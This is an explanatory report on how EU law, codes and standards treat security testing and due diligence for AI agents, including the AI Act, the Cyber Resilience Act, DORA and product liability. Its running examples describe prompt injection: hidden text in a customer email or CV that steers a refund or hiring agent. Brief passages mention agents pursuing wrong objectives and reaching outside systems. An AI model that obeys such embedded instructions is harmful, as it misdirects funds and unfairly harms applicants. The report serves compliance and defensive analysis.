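# Regulatory expectations for security testing of autonomous AI systems

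## What security testing and due diligence mean for AI systems that act

Security testing of an AI system means attacking it under controlled conditions to learn how it fails and how much damage the failure does. Due diligence is the care a developer took before and after release and can demonstrate with records made at the time. Laws, codes and technical standards increasingly call for both from companies whose AI systems act on their own, for example by sending emails or moving money, where older systems drafted text for a person to read. The central law in Europe is the AI Act of 2024, supplemented by a code of practice for the most capable models and by technical standards still in preparation. United States law relies more on companies' published commitments and general rules about reasonable care. Cybersecurity agencies in several countries have also written guidance specifically for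 AI systems that act on their own.

### What an agent is

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps through tools such as email, code or payments, with little human approval in between. The AI Act does not define the term, but the European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing rules for AI systems and models cover agents. Official descriptions agree on the essentials. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent as one or more generative models joined to "scaffolding", the software through which a model can use tools. A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffolding is ordinary program code that treats some of that text as a command, runs it, and returns the result to the model, which then produces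 the next step.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent adjusts its plan according to results, retrying or changing approach when a step fails. How much any of this matters depends on the agent's design. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, separates two properties. "Action-space" is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do, and "autonomy" is how far it decides the steps for itself. A programming agent that can list files but needs approval to open one is low on both, while one that browses the web, writes code and releases it to customers unsupervised is high on both, even though the two might run on the same model.

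### Why action changes the problem

A reader can ignore a wrong answer from an AI system, but if the system makes a wrong payment, the money has left the account and someone has to get it back. NIST makes the same distinction by limiting its questions to systems that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which excludes ordinary chatbots.

Reversibility has become one of the main measures of an agent's risk. An agent that books a meeting for the wrong day can rebook it, but it can't take back an email to a customer, and a contract may be binding. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, applied this idea to its own IT support. Dayos scored every type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without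 an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and releases of live software.

Speed makes matters worse, since an agent can take many wrong steps before a supervisor notices the first. An agent's valid credentials also make its misuse harder to detect. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, describes a scenario in which a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every recorded action. A complete log can therefore fail to reveal an attack,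 which is a problem for anyone who hopes to prove care from records.

Another difference is what the tester has to trust. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to NIST's questions, contrasts traditional software, which executes instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, with agents, which select their own actions. It therefore describes extending trust from a system's execution to its judgment. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among those who answered NIST that agents bring novel threats, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

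### The refund agent and prompt injection

The example used from here on is an online retailer's customer-service agent. It has tools to read emails sent to the support address, look up orders in the customer database, and issue refunds through the retailer's payment company. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent finds the order, checks the complaint against the refund policy, refunds €40 and sends a polite reply. No employee sees the exchange. Nannini and colleagues list customer service, including refunds, among the most common uses of agents.

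Now suppose an email contains an extra paragraph, perhaps in white letters on a white background. The paragraph states that the refund policy changed this morning and that the agent should refund every order on the account for the past year to a new card number. The scaffolding passes the retailer's instructions, the order history and the email to the model as text. The model cannot reliably distinguish the retailer's sentences from a stranger's. If it produces the refund commands, the scaffolding runs them.

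This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needed no password or programming error. Such instructions can be hidden in emails, web pages, or the text a tool sends back to the model. The Australian Signals Directorate uses an older security term, "confused deputy", for the general pattern in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged agent to do what they could not do directly.

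How much the attack costs depends on the refund tool's permissions as well as the model. If the tool can refund only the original card, and only up to the price of one order, the hidden paragraph achieves little whatever text the model produces. One successful attack could be expensive if the tool accepts any card and any amount. A test of the model alone would miss this difference, which is the main reason to test the assembled agent with its real permissions.

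### Three things that "security testing" can mean

People use the phrase for three separate inquiries.

**Hijacking** tests check whether an outsider can take control of the agent. For the refund agent, the tester sends hostile emails and checks whether the agent sends money. The AI Act's cybersecurity rule for high-risk systems (its category for uses such as recruitment and credit decisions) focuses on hijacking. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must withstand outsiders who exploit a weakness to change what the system does, what it produces or how well it works. The rule also covers earlier attacks, such as tampering with training data. NIST's questions also cover hijacking, along with hidden backdoors in models.

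**Attacks by the agent.** Testers check whether the agent itself can break into other systems, either because a user asks it to or in pursuit of its own goal. They give the model hacking tasks and measure how far it gets. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists "cyber offence" among the four risks that signatories of the European code must always analyse. NIST asked respondents about models that threaten a system's security by pursuing the wrong objective, even though nobody has compromised them. It told respondents it did not want comments on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, which it handles in separate guidelines. The two subjects are hard to separate, as the 2026 incidents showed when agents under test reached outside systems.

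One security question is whether someone can steal the model. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the owner's safeguards. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses "security mitigations" to mean protection against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. The commitment lapses once the company publishes the weights, and it exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download. These exceptions make sense for theft but would not for hijacking, because a hostile email can just as easily trick an agent that runs on a freely downloadable model into losing money.

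A good result on one of these inquiries tells a reader very little about the others. The company behind the refund agent's model might guard its weights well and find that the model has little ability to hack, yet a customer could still trick the agent into paying out with the right message. The AI Act also uses "cybersecurity" in more than one sense. In Article 15, it mainly means protecting a working system from interference. In the duties for the most capable models, which appear on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, it means protecting the model and its physical infrastructure, while a separate clause requires adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave. When a company reports that it has "tested security", it is therefore useful to ask what it tested and against whom.

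### Due diligence before sale and after harm

A developer may have to prove its care in two quite different legal settings.

The earlier one, which European product law calls a conformity assessment, takes place before the product reaches the market. The provider, or for some products an outside body, uses written evidence to show that the system meets a list of requirements set in advance. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page turns the AI Act's rule into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system has documented error rates and limits, and whether someone has completed and recorded tests under difficult conditions. For the most capable general-purpose models, the counterpart is the Model Report, in which a signatory of the code sets out a model's risks, tests and safeguards for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm for AI.

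The other setting arises after something has gone wrong, such as when a fraudster has emptied the refund budget and a court or regulator wants to know whether the developer took reasonable care. The answer depends on what the developer knew about prompt injection, what it tried, what the results were and what it changed because of them, and no checklist can settle it. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives an example in which a payment takes seconds and the company must explain much later which model ran, what data the agent used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues count among the laws facing agent providers, an injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not prove fault. Test records still matter there as evidence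 about whether the product was defective.

A test report can be adequate for release but weak evidence after an incident. Suppose the developer tests the refund agent in March with several hundred hostile emails, files a good result and releases it. In June it switches the agent to a newer model without repeating the test, and the fraud happens in August. The March report may have been adequate for release, but it provides almost no evidence about the agent that paid the fraudster. Test records can also count against the company. If a test exposed a weakness and the company released the system without a fix or an explanation, the record is evidence that the company knew about the weakness.

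Even so, Samwald and colleagues, drafters of the European code, argue for keeping more records of serious incidents. They point out that information leading up to an incident is scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the event, so the company has to set up its record-keeping beforehand. They also state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without records, a company has nothing to contradict a claimant's account of its conduct.

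### Who holds which evidence

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. It defines a deployer as an organisation that uses a system in its own work. Agents usually involve two providers, because the firm that builds the agent tends to rent its model from another company. Nannini and colleagues stress that the model and the agent are regulated separately, and that the company behind each has its own duties.

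For the refund agent, the evidence splits three ways:

| Role | In the example | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The AI company that trained the model | Adversarial tests of the bare model; how it trained the model; who can reach the weights |
| System provider | The software firm that built the agent | The agent's tools, permissions and standing instructions; tests of the whole agent against hostile emails |
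| Deployer | The retailer | The real emails and refunds; the spending limits it chose; which employees could intervene |

None of them can reconstruct the August fraud alone. The retailer can see that a refund went out but perhaps not why the model produced the command, and the model provider may never have known that its model could spend money. The AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring model providers to give technical documentation to the firms that build on their models. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency, lists the relevant annex in its summary of the Act. There was still no settled view of what this documentation should contain for agents in January 2026, when NIST asked industry which upstream records would help the builders of agents and which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities.

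A company can also be both provider and deployer, as when a retailer commissions an agent and puts it into service under its own name. The retailer then needs the builder's test results in its own files. It should secure them in the contract, since a supplier facing a lawsuit has less reason to share them.

### How much force each kind of rule has

The documents that call for testing differ greatly in what happens to a company that disregards them. From strongest to weakest:

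| Kind of rule | Example | What following it earns | What ignoring it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | EU AI Act | Lawful access to the market | Regulators can impose penalties |
| Harmonised standard | The draft European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI | A presumption of conformity, once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard | The provider must prove compliance another way |
| Code of practice | The EU code for general-purpose models | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | The provider must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means |
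| Voluntary framework | Singapore's framework for agents | No legal status; a structure to work from | No penalty for that alone |
| Official guidance | The six agencies' advice on agents | No legal status; some evidence of care | No penalty for that alone |

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the Commission's request, that spells out how to meet a legal requirement. It ranks above the code because a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard for the same duties appears. The standards are late, and EU legislators gave the delay as one reason for amending the AI Act in July 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*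 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

The guidance in the two lowest rows can still affect a company's legal liability. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A claimant can also cite official advice as evidence of what a careful company would have known. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and they describe a scenario in which an attacker moves from a support-ticket agent to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A retailer that gave its agent an unlimited refund tool after May 2026 would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

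The AI Act, by contrast, may not require any security test of the refund agent. Nannini and colleagues classify an ordinary customer-service agent as having transparency duties under the Act, and as high-risk only if it takes part in something like credit or insurance decisions. The Act is the strongest rule in the table, but it would then leave the agent's resistance to hostile emails to the weaker rules and to how a court interprets them after a loss.

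## European product rules for AI systems

Suppose the firm behind the refund agent launches a second product, using the same model and scaffolding, to handle a personnel department's inbox. The agent compares each CV with the job description, ranks the applicants, invites the top ten to interview and sends the rest a rejection. An applicant could hide white text in a CV telling the agent to rank them first, which is the same trick as hiding the paragraph about refunds.

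The AI Act normally doesn't require security testing for the refund agent, but it classes the CV agent as high-risk, so the provider must manage its risks, test it, document it and assess its conformity before selling it. Three other European laws, on product cybersecurity, financial firms and liability, cover part of what the Act leaves out.

### How purpose decides the category

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the recruitment uses include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The list does not include handling refunds for faulty products, and the Commission can add uses only by formal amendment.

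Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases this assessment on the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation together. The system's degree of autonomy hardly matters. The Commission explains that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because it does not change the system's purpose. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but never for a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants on their work histories is hard to describe as anything but profiling. Splitting the CV agent into separate agents for reading, scoring and writing letters would not avoid the classification either, because the draft treats linked agents as a single system when together they serve a high-risk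 purpose.

Under the draft, if a company markets an all-purpose office agent and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the agent's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's own examples show the agent sorting CVs.

A customer can also move a system into the high-risk category. A retailer that buys the refund agent and uses it to assess job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25 in the Official Journal of the European Union, the original firm must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. One sentence in the product's terms can therefore leave the retailer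 responsible for compliance without a right to this information or access.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, but Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) expects national authorities to use them as a starting point. It also reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

### Testing against thresholds fixed beforehand

Article 9 requires a risk management system that operates throughout the product's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of normal use, estimate them under both normal use and foreseeable misuse, add any risks that data from live use reveals, and adopt measures against them.

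Article 9 covers risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so even if the refund agent were high-risk, the article would have little to do with the retailer's lost money. The doctored CV matters under Article 9 because it pushes an honest applicant off the shortlist. The article is also limited to risks that better design or better information could reasonably reduce.

Under paragraph 6, the purpose of testing is to find the most suitable measures and to ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. Paragraph 8 allows the provider to test at any point in development but requires testing before sale. Tests must be run "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

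For the CV agent, the metric could be the share of doctored CVs that reach the shortlist, and the threshold could be 1%. The threshold has to be probabilistic because a model may respond differently to the same CV on different runs. A few clean results prove little, since an agent that shortlists one doctored CV in a hundred would still pass 50 independent attempts about 60% of the time. Setting the threshold before testing also matters, because a firm that has seen its results can always pick one that its product meets.

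The Act gives no figure for any kind of attack, and the provider sets the threshold. Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not say who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) may disagree later. One firm could set a threshold of 1% and a competitor 10%, both in writing and in advance, and the authority could assess them only against Article 9's requirement that thresholds be "appropriate".

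The rules set no tolerable failure rate, and legislators expected technical standards to fill that gap. Leaving the number out is reasonable in that a rate tolerable for an agent that drafts interview questions would be reckless for one that rejects people, and any measured rate depends on how hard the testers tried. These reasons support different thresholds for different uses, but they don't explain why the seller alone should choose them.

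### Resistance to attack under Article 15

Commentaries do not agree on the paragraph numbers of Article 15, so it is worth taking them from the Act. In the European Commission's text they run as follows:

| Paragraph | Subject |
|---|---|
| 15(1) | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life |
| 15(2) | The Commission's task of encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods |
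| 15(3) | Accuracy levels and metrics, which the provider declares in the instructions for use |
| 15(4) | Robustness against errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| 15(5) | Cybersecurity: resistance to outsiders who exploit weaknesses |

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. It treats a disruption as a cybersecurity matter when an outsider causes it deliberately. For example, if a recruitment agent skips half of an applicant's work history because the CV is in an unusual file format, the problem falls under Article 15(4), on robustness. Hidden instructions in a CV fall under Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, because someone put them there to manipulate the agent.

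Paragraph 5 lists the attacks that a provider must address where appropriate: tampering with training data or with ready-made components used in training, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It does not name prompt injection, but its general duty to resist interference by unauthorised third parties covers it. A job applicant who puts instructions to the ranking software in a CV seems to be unauthorised, because the employer invited the CV and not the instructions. A defence lawyer might object that the invitation to send a CV was authorisation enough.

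Paragraph 2 calls on the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not mention cybersecurity. Article 13 does, however, require providers to state in the instructions for use the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested the system, along with foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. An employer choosing between two CV agents could compare those statements, but no rule yet requires the two sellers to measure the same thing in the same way.

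### Who checks the provider's work

The provider records all this in technical documentation that must allow an authority to assess whether the system complies. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment. For most Annex III systems, including those used in recruitment, Article 43(2) prescribes "internal control", which involves no notified body (an outside assessor approved by a member state). The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* requires the provider to verify its own quality management system, examine its technical documentation against the requirements, and check that its development process matches that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

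For the CV agent, the same company therefore chooses the threshold, runs the test, judges the remaining risk and certifies the result. An authority can demand the file afterwards, and breaches of a provider's duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). That authority is usually national, but since the 2026 amendment the AI Office supervises systems made by the same corporate group as the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. The firm in the example rents its model, so it would answer to a national authority.

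Self-assessment is ordinary in European product law, so it would be unfair to call it a loophole invented for AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the Act also allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III after weighing how well internal control works and whether enough capable notified bodies exist. For agents, having enough capable bodies may be the harder condition to meet, since assessors would need people who know how to attack these systems.

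A stricter rule already applies to biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for those standards. If neither exists, providers must use a notified body. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's assessment procedure. In every case, a substantial modification after release requires a new assessment.

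### The dates after the 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the CV agent, and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The Commission had proposed to tie the start to the readiness of the standards, but the legislators chose fixed delays instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers now know when the duties start, but the standards may not be finished by then.

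| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | Security testing of financial firms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | The revised Product Liability Directive, for products sold after that date |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
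| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI embedded in products |

The amendment also clarifies a grace period. A provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, unless the design changes significantly. This probably helps makers of fixed-function devices more than makers of agents. An agent firm that replaces the underlying model every few months would struggle to argue that its design had not changed, and one that kept an old model to preserve the exemption would be selling a product with increasingly outdated defences.

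Machinery no longer falls under the main AI product rules. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The standards in December 2026

Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that should turn words like "appropriate" into requirements that engineers can test. They missed a first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

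The Official Journal has so far cited one AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its work. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026. A firm that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity for its quality system, but not for its agent's resistance to doctored CVs. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality and standards portal, lists the related standards still in development on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity.

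The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is meant to address Article 15(5). National standards bodies received it for comment in May 2026, and the German body, DIN (2026), took public comments until 15 July. Under CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a provider starts with the system's circumstances, identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats against it and the resulting risks, and then moves on to measures, tests and documentation. The draft includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack that Article 15(5) names. Its testing chapter has headings for adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team testing that combines several attacks, and the events in a system's life that trigger a test.

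The important advance for agents is in the draft's definitions. The draft defines indirect prompt injection as an attack in which someone embeds instructions in data that an AI system later processes, which describes the doctored CV exactly. Its coverage is less encouraging, with only about one page of measures against threats to generative AI, compared with about eleven pages against the older attack types.

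The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but it seems unlikely to supply the missing thresholds. The acceptance criteria for tests share one page with four other headings, which leaves little room for figures suited to different systems and attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. A provider that follows the standard will probably still choose its own pass mark, but it will have to set it by a method that an authority can check.

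CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets a draft approved at the comment stage skip the final formal vote, with the committee dealing with the comments in the next version. The first edition could therefore contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters because companies will rely on a text that private bodies draft, and DIN charges about €150 for the draft.

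Until the Official Journal cites prEN 18282, a provider has only the Act to comply with. It can follow the draft, an international standard or published security guidance, and many will, but this gives no presumption of conformity, so the provider must explain in its technical documentation why its measures are adequate. The Commission could also issue common specifications, which would carry the same presumption as a cited standard. The provider of the CV agent assesses its own conformity in either case, so the delay gives it more to justify but doesn't change the procedure.

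### The Cyber Resilience Act and stand-alone software

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers the security of the ordinary software around a model, which neither the AI Act nor prEN 18282 is meant to secure. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Stand-alone software counts, whether or not it contains AI and whatever its purpose. The refund agent can therefore fall under the Cyber Resilience Act even though it falls outside the AI Act.

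Whether the Act covers an agent depends on how the firm delivers it. If the retailer installs the agent on its own machines, or uses an app that relies on the firm's servers, the firm is selling a product, and the Act covers those servers too. If the agent is an online service with nothing to install, the Act generally does not cover it, although other cybersecurity law may apply to the company that runs it. The Act also does not cover an agent that a retailer builds solely for its own use, because nobody places it on the market. Many firms sell agents as hosted services, so this is a considerable gap, and it exists regardless of how much harm the agent could do.

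The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and design it accordingly. Based on that assessment, the manufacturer must sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit the points where an attacker can get in, and reduce the damage an incident can cause, for example by capping refunds. Annex I also requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security during its support period, which normally lasts at least five years, so a single test before release is not enough. As under the AI Act, the manufacturer chooses the method and the pass mark.

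The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is difficult to apply to agents. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or susceptibility that a cyber threat can exploit, and it is widely known that models cannot reliably separate instructions from other text. Read strictly, the rule might keep almost every agent that handles strangers' emails off the market. Under a more workable reading, the rule applies to the product as a whole, so a weakness in the model is no longer exploitable in practice once the refund tool has tight limits. No court has settled the point, so a careful firm would record its reasoning.

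The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products that were already on sale. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If a fraudster emptied the refund budget through an installed agent today, the software firm's first two deadlines would run from when it became aware of the exploitation. The firm would need a contract or a monitoring system to get such news from the retailer quickly.

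The Cyber Resilience Act's remaining duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for the CV agent. If the firm sells that agent as installable software, both laws apply to it, and their cybersecurity requirements overlap. Under Article 42(3) of the amended AI Act, a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The system must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

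A conventional penetration test of the servers will not earn this benefit, because in the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union (2024) expects the risk assessment for such a system to include AI-specific weaknesses such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The AI Act's assessment procedure also generally applies, so the CV agent's provider still assesses its own compliance, though stricter procedures remain for certain sensitive products such as password managers. The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

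### Penetration testing of financial firms

Financial firms face the most demanding testing rules of the group. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, payment companies and others. All but the smallest must test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers may be employees, but they must be independent of the people responsible for the system. DORA has no special rules for AI, so a bank must test an agent that approves payments as it would any other system that supports a critical function.

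Firms that the authorities select for their importance must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Specialists first study which criminals or states are likely to target the firm and how they work. A red team then imitates these attackers against live systems for at least twelve weeks, while most of the firm's staff do not know about the test. The authority approves the scope beforehand, which can include suppliers' systems. Afterwards the firm writes a plan to fix what the team found, and the authority attests that the test met the rules. Large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always hire external testers, and other firms must do so for at least every third test.

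Unlike the CV agent's self-assessment, this exercise involves outsiders, live conditions and a regulator who sees the plan before the test begins. It still has no numerical pass mark. It produces a list of weaknesses and a duty to repair them, which may suit agents better than a percentage would. The exercise is expensive, and it tests for prompt injection only if the scenarios include it.

In the running example, the retailer's payment company is a financial firm, but the retailer is not. A red team could spend three months on the payment company, find it well defended, and learn nothing about the refund agent, because the agent's fraudulent refunds would arrive through the proper channel with valid credentials.

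### Evidence after harm: the Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and a company can lose a case under it because of a weak test record. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The Directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes even if the owner also uses it privately. It does not cover the retailer's stolen refunds, because the retailer is a company and its loss is purely financial, or a rejected applicant's complaint of discrimination. The retailer and the applicant would have to rely on other law, such as contract, negligence or equality law.

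An agent on a home computer might read a hidden instruction in an email and delete a family's photographs. The family has the burden of proof but cannot see inside the agent, so the Product Liability Directive makes their claim easier to prove. Once they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test reports, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

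The court also presumes a defect if the family shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The security duties of the Cyber Resilience Act will probably count as such requirements once they apply, so a skipped test could count against the developer both with the regulator and in the claim. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, if the family shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions, but in practice it will need records made at the time.

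The fact that a stranger wrote the malicious email doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the family. Where national law keeps the defence, the developer may argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but that argument looks weak now that prompt injection is so well documented. The developer also can't rely on the product having been sound when it was sold if the defect came from a later update under its control or from its failure to supply a security update. Claimants can generally sue up to ten years after the product went on the market, and up to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A developer that deletes its test logs when it retires a model may therefore lack the evidence to defend itself.

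## European duties for the most capable models

The refund agent and the CV agent both run on a model that another company trained. If that model is among the most capable on the market, its provider has further duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, whatever its customers build with it. These duties concern systemic risk, which is harm that comes from a model's most advanced abilities and could spread across the EU market. An AI-driven attack on a power grid could qualify, but a retailer's losses on refunds would not.

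Article 55, as it appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
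- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The article does not specify a protocol, a number of attacks or an acceptable level of risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out a procedure in ten commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains their full text.

Few companies have these duties. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The chairs who led drafting of the chapter assumed this threshold would cover only 5 to 15 providers. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass it within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or give providers a quick way to contest it.

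Signing the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

### From a legal duty to a sequence of steps

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, its standing policy for managing systemic risk. The framework defines "systemic risk tiers", measurable levels of ability, and describes the safeguards the company would need at each one. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do, so the company has to plan for a more dangerous model. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approval and review the framework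 at least once a year after the model's launch.

The company then identifies each model's risks. It must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies. In a cyber scenario, a criminal gang might use the model to find flaws in hospital software and attack many hospitals at once.

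The analysis combines outside information, such as past incidents and forecasts, with evaluations of the model. The company works out how an ability could lead to harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or a word like "moderate". Evaluations must include open-ended testing as well as fixed tasks, because fixed tasks can reveal only the kinds of problems their designers anticipated.

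The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. It compares its findings with its risk tiers and adds a safety margin, in case the testers underestimated the model or someone later gets around its safeguards. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from sale. Safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. They must withstand deliberate attacks, such as retraining the model to remove its refusals.

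The company reports all this to the AI Office in the Model Report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, plus at least five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the company from sending only its most flattering samples, and the AI Office can ask for more.

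Like the provider of the CV agent, a signatory writes its own thresholds and judges its own results. The main difference is that a signatory must normally give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, whereas a national authority may never ask for the CV agent's file. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay.

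The company must update the report when something materially undermines its justification, such as further training or access to new tools. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed.

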